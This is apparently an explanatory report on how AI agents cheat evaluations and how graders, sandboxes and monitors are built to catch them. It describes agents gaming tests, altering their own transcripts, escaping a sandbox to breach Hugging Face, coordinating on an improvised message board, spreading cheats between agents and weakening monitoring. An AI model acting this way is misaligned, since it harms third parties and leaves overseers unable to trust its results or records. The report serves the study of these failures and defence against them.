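The coding company Cognition asks maintainers to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, with more than 20 maintainers together spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another model can adjust the tests to fit the names an agent chose, which would prevent the naming fault in SWE-bench Verified.

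One task required a new function to handle every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but a later change to the function could have split the message between two places. The maintainer's rule caught this problem, which a test of the output would have missed.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43 percent more essential requirements and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. The new tasks also require larger changes, so stricter grading may explain only part of these drops.

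This approach moves some of the risk to the model judges, which a submission might persuade or confuse. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent leakage, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in the requirements.

### Comparing the work with a professional's

Even a long list of requirements may not capture everything that matters in a design or an animation. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers. They first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards. Their evaluators instead compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, which helps them see what the written instructions left out, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

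Trained people have to examine every result, which would be far too slow and expensive for most reinforcement learning. They also have a fixed time for each project and could miss a hidden fault. The index leaves out some work that is hard to judge on its evaluation website, such as back-end programming.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time. But the best agent at the time completed only 2.5 percent of the projects, so evaluators who rejected everything would also have agreed almost always. Scores have since risen a lot, so close decisions are probably more common now.

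### Attacking the grader before release

Designers can look for bad rules before an agent finds them. Each FrontierCode author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it past the grader. The author also writes an unusual but valid solution to check that the grader accepts it, because a designer who only blocks bad solutions may end up rejecting good ones. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, then searches for more exploits.

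Some of this work can be automated. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to graders before training begins. Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs.

Review takes skilled people's time and can find only the faults that reviewers think to look for or their tools are built to detect. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 tasks and OpenAI kept 500, yet the later audit still found 82 faulty ones. The engineers doing the audit knew where to look because a strong model had repeatedly failed some of the tasks. Designers therefore need to keep reviewing a benchmark after release, especially when new models produce unexpected results.

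### Tracing a suspicious score

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach doesn't fix a bad rule, but it makes a bad rule easier to find. If the agent could have tampered with the grader, an engineer investigating a suspicious score has to check both the agent's changes and the rule. Once tampering is ruled out and there is no sign of leaked answers, the rule is the likely cause.

Zhu and colleagues used this kind of clue when they repaired CVE-Bench. In trial runs, agents kept passing one type of task that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only that something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. Blocking direct access lowered their success rate by 10 percentage points.

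A fault in the rules is also repeatable. As Zhang points out, a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. So an engineer can reproduce the error from a saved submission and correct the rule. If the agent could also have changed the grader or the saved results, the engineer would first have to work out which records to trust.

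## How a trained agent differs from a cheating player

An evaluator investigating a suspicious agent run has an advantage over a game company investigating a player, because the evaluator owns the machine the agent used. But the evaluator also has disadvantages, because an agent may attack systems outside its sandbox and training can teach it to cheat.

### Ownership of the machine

Game companies put anti-cheat software in the kernel because the player controls the rest of the PC. An evaluator controls the agent's sandbox and can watch it from outside, copy its contents, stop it at any moment and grade the work on a fresh machine. This largely removes the man-at-the-end attacker, who controls the machine running the protected software, so agent evaluation has no counterpart to kernel inspection of a hostile owner's computer.

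Ownership does not guarantee accurate records, though. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to alter the transcripts of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found successful tampering in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The tampering was all small in scale, and it made the agent appear to have run a different command from the one it ran. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may describe different logs. Either way, the safest record of what an agent ran is one made outside the sandbox.

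### Escape from the sandbox

In that evaluation, agents broke out through a package server and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI owned every machine the agents were supposed to use, but the agents reached other people's machines through a service they were allowed to contact.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had no direct internet access and that the flaw they found in the package server was previously unknown. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests so it could measure their full ability.

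According to the technical report, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Hugging Face had found the intrusion independently, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement described them as looking for test solutions. According to METR, however, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could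 tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the flags would have passed.

METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and warns that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports no redactions that mattered to its conclusions other than those it notes. The motive is therefore less certain than the break-in.

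Impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Similarly, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured a cybersecurity test and made it impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It set off an alert and did no damage. Finding and removing broken tasks is usually done to keep scores accurate, but these cases show that it is also a security measure.

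Anthropic, which develops Claude, has had the same problem as OpenAI. It has assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth only when assembling records for METR.

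A cheating player spoils a match, but an agent that escapes can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. The evaluator's trust boundary therefore has to account for every service the agent can reach, including one that only supplies software. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run behind two independent layers of network isolation, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain accessible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the lasting lessons as older than the incident. They are isolating anything that executes code and monitoring credentials.

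### More time to check and no human limit

A shooter game's server has only a few milliseconds to process a move, but an agent's environment can hold a command until another model has reviewed it, because the agent will wait. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode that does this for actions needing extra permissions. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

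Low latency therefore matters less for agents, which gives the evaluator more defences to choose from, but human response can still be too slow. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag concerning activity. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

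Unusually good performance is harder to judge in agents than in players. An aimbot sends valid input, but using one is cheating because the game is supposed to test a person. An agent that works faster or more accurately than any person may be doing exactly what its developer wants. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the human limits that game detectors depend on. They can still investigate scores that exceed a physical limit, such as the speed of a chip, but most tasks have no such limit.

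*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes looking for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores. This produced many false alarms, and telling a clever optimization from a hack often required knowledge of the subject. The method was also useless on pass-or-fail tasks, because a successful cheat received the same score as an honest solution.

### Penalties that an agent does not feel

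A cheating player usually has to buy the cheat and risks losing an account, but neither applies to an agent that uses an exploit.

Telling a model that it is being watched does not reliably replace these deterrents. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) tested models on a quiz that they could not solve honestly. The models were told that they were under observation and forbidden to cheat, but some still cheated consistently.

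METR added different instructions to a task on which OpenAI's o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the results. The model planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the increase may be chance, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem. The model also did not simply misunderstand what the user wanted. In one case, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

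METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, and paid them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Instructions have worked better in some later tests, including Chen and colleagues' experiment with exposed labels. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But an evaluator can't assume that the next model will respond as well.

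### How training makes a rare cheat common

Training can make cheating more frequent without anyone intending it. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose a model chooses between cheating and honest work, and each training update multiplies the probability of an option by

exp(0.1 × reward)

and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model cheats in 0.1 percent of attempts and earns a reward of 1 when it does. Honest work earns 0.3 on average. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between the options, so after *n* updates

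odds of cheating = (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × exp(0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × *n*)

The odds grow by about 7 percent with each update and become even when *n* = ln(999) ÷ 0.07, or after about 99 updates.

| Updates | Attempts in which the model cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 99 | 51% |
| 150 | 97% |

A developer who reads a small sample of transcripts could easily miss the problem for the first 50 updates. If the cheat were ten times rarer at the start, the agent would reach even odds of cheating only 33 updates later.

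By the same formula, if the grader catches half the cheats and gives them 0, cheating gets an average reward of 0.5, and the agent is as likely to cheat as not after about 346 updates. The grader has to catch more than 70 percent of cheats before cheating gets less reward than honest work and becomes less frequent. If a repair makes the cheat worthless, cheating declines from the beginning.

Real training may not follow this illustration so closely. A model may never try the cheat, in which case training can't reinforce it, and honest work usually improves, which reduces the cheat's advantage. But OpenAI found the same basic process when it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Cheating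 of this kind became more common across the training runs that contributed to the incident. That increase matches the illustration, although OpenAI doesn't give the rates in its text and other causes may have contributed.

A developer who leaves a loophole open in training may produce a model that looks for loopholes elsewhere, whereas a game company that leaves one open has to deal with the players who use it. This is probably the most important way the agent problem is harder.

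### Rates in 2025 and 2026

In METR's 2025 figures, the cheating rate varied widely by task. An early version of o3, tested before release, cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software.

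By 2026, cheating could determine the result of an evaluation. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

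| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

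Other 2026 rates vary as widely. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures are based on different tasks and definitions of cheating, so they can't show whether it has increased since 2025.

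More capable models do not consistently cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating across the models it tested, and suggests that training methods also matter. The studies Rogero reviews have conflicting results. Even at a constant rate, cheating would become a bigger problem if the cheats became more harmful, as the Hugging Face incident suggests they can.

### Effects beyond the original cheat

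Unlike a player who uses an aimbot, a model that learns to cheat seems to become more likely to misbehave in other ways. Rogero summarizes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

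MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to disobey when it exploits a grader after being told not to, but can learn the same action without learning disobedience if its instructions permit it. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works and that later work has found gaps in it. The Anthropic researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

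Inoculation prompting has no obvious equivalent in games. Allowing aimbots would bring them within the rules, but it wouldn't improve the matches. Telling a model during training that a behaviour is allowed, however, may change what the model learns from that behaviour.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares this method with penalizing attempts in which a monitor detects reward hacking and with giving those attempts a negative reward. The researchers used the coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests and another that rewarded the model partly for flattering a user in a medical conversation.

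The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole, and did not significantly increase reward hacking. This helps developers who can't find or remove every loophole, but it is no improvement over a secure environment. Results varied between training runs, and the monitors made mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter model may also be easier to correct than one that can recognize and evade a monitor.

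### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

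Seven percent of agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When their instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted it.

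When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

An agent that sees a cheat in a shared record immediately has a working example, whereas a player who meets a cheater still has to find and buy the cheat. Labeling the cheat as rejected leaves the example readable, so designers should consider deleting rejected cheats from any record that other agents can read.

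Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Timing appears to matter, because a warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

The habit persisted within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, and doing so is much easier than reversing something a model has learned in training.

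Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setup. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results show how cheating can spread once it appears but not how often it would appear in ordinary work.

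### Hardening the environment or training the agent

In 2025, METR proposed using monitors to find reward hacks and then fixing the scoring code, because punishing the model could teach it to cheat less visibly. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that harder environments reduce reward hacking.

They disagree mainly about whether hardening can keep up with agents. Rogero describes agents that failed to find an answer on the web, looked for the test's source code, and then tried to get around the block on accessing it. Poolside saw a similar progression when it closed one source of answers after another. The designer has to find every gap, because a capable agent may need only one.

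Before the Hugging Face attack, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised package server offline, replaced it and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board on the same kind of server. Many of these agents used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The repair closed the known routes but couldn't remove anything the model had learned from them. There was no comparison model without that training, so nobody can tell how much the training contributed to what the agents did after the repair.

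AISI calls training models not to cheat "a more fundamental fix", but warns that it may not be easy. Agents also work in places no evaluator has secured, which is one reason to want this fix. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program at work may have no hidden tests or separate grader. Rogero cites a study in which the research lab Transluce examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. In nearly 2 percent of the sessions in one data set, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

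OpenAI is strengthening its research infrastructure and adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. It makes sense to harden the environment first and then train the agent not to exploit the loopholes that remain, because any loophole left open during training can reward the behaviour that the reward models are meant to discourage.

If an environment is secure enough to offer no way to cheat, an honest model and a dishonest one will both have clean records. To learn how a model behaves when cheating is possible, an evaluator needs a separate test with known loopholes, such as the ones planted in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. The test must be securely contained, and its results should not be used in the training reward.

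A low measured rate of cheating can mean that an agent rarely cheats or that it avoids getting caught. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR would worry more if future models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment, so a model that behaves well around planted loopholes may have recognized the test.
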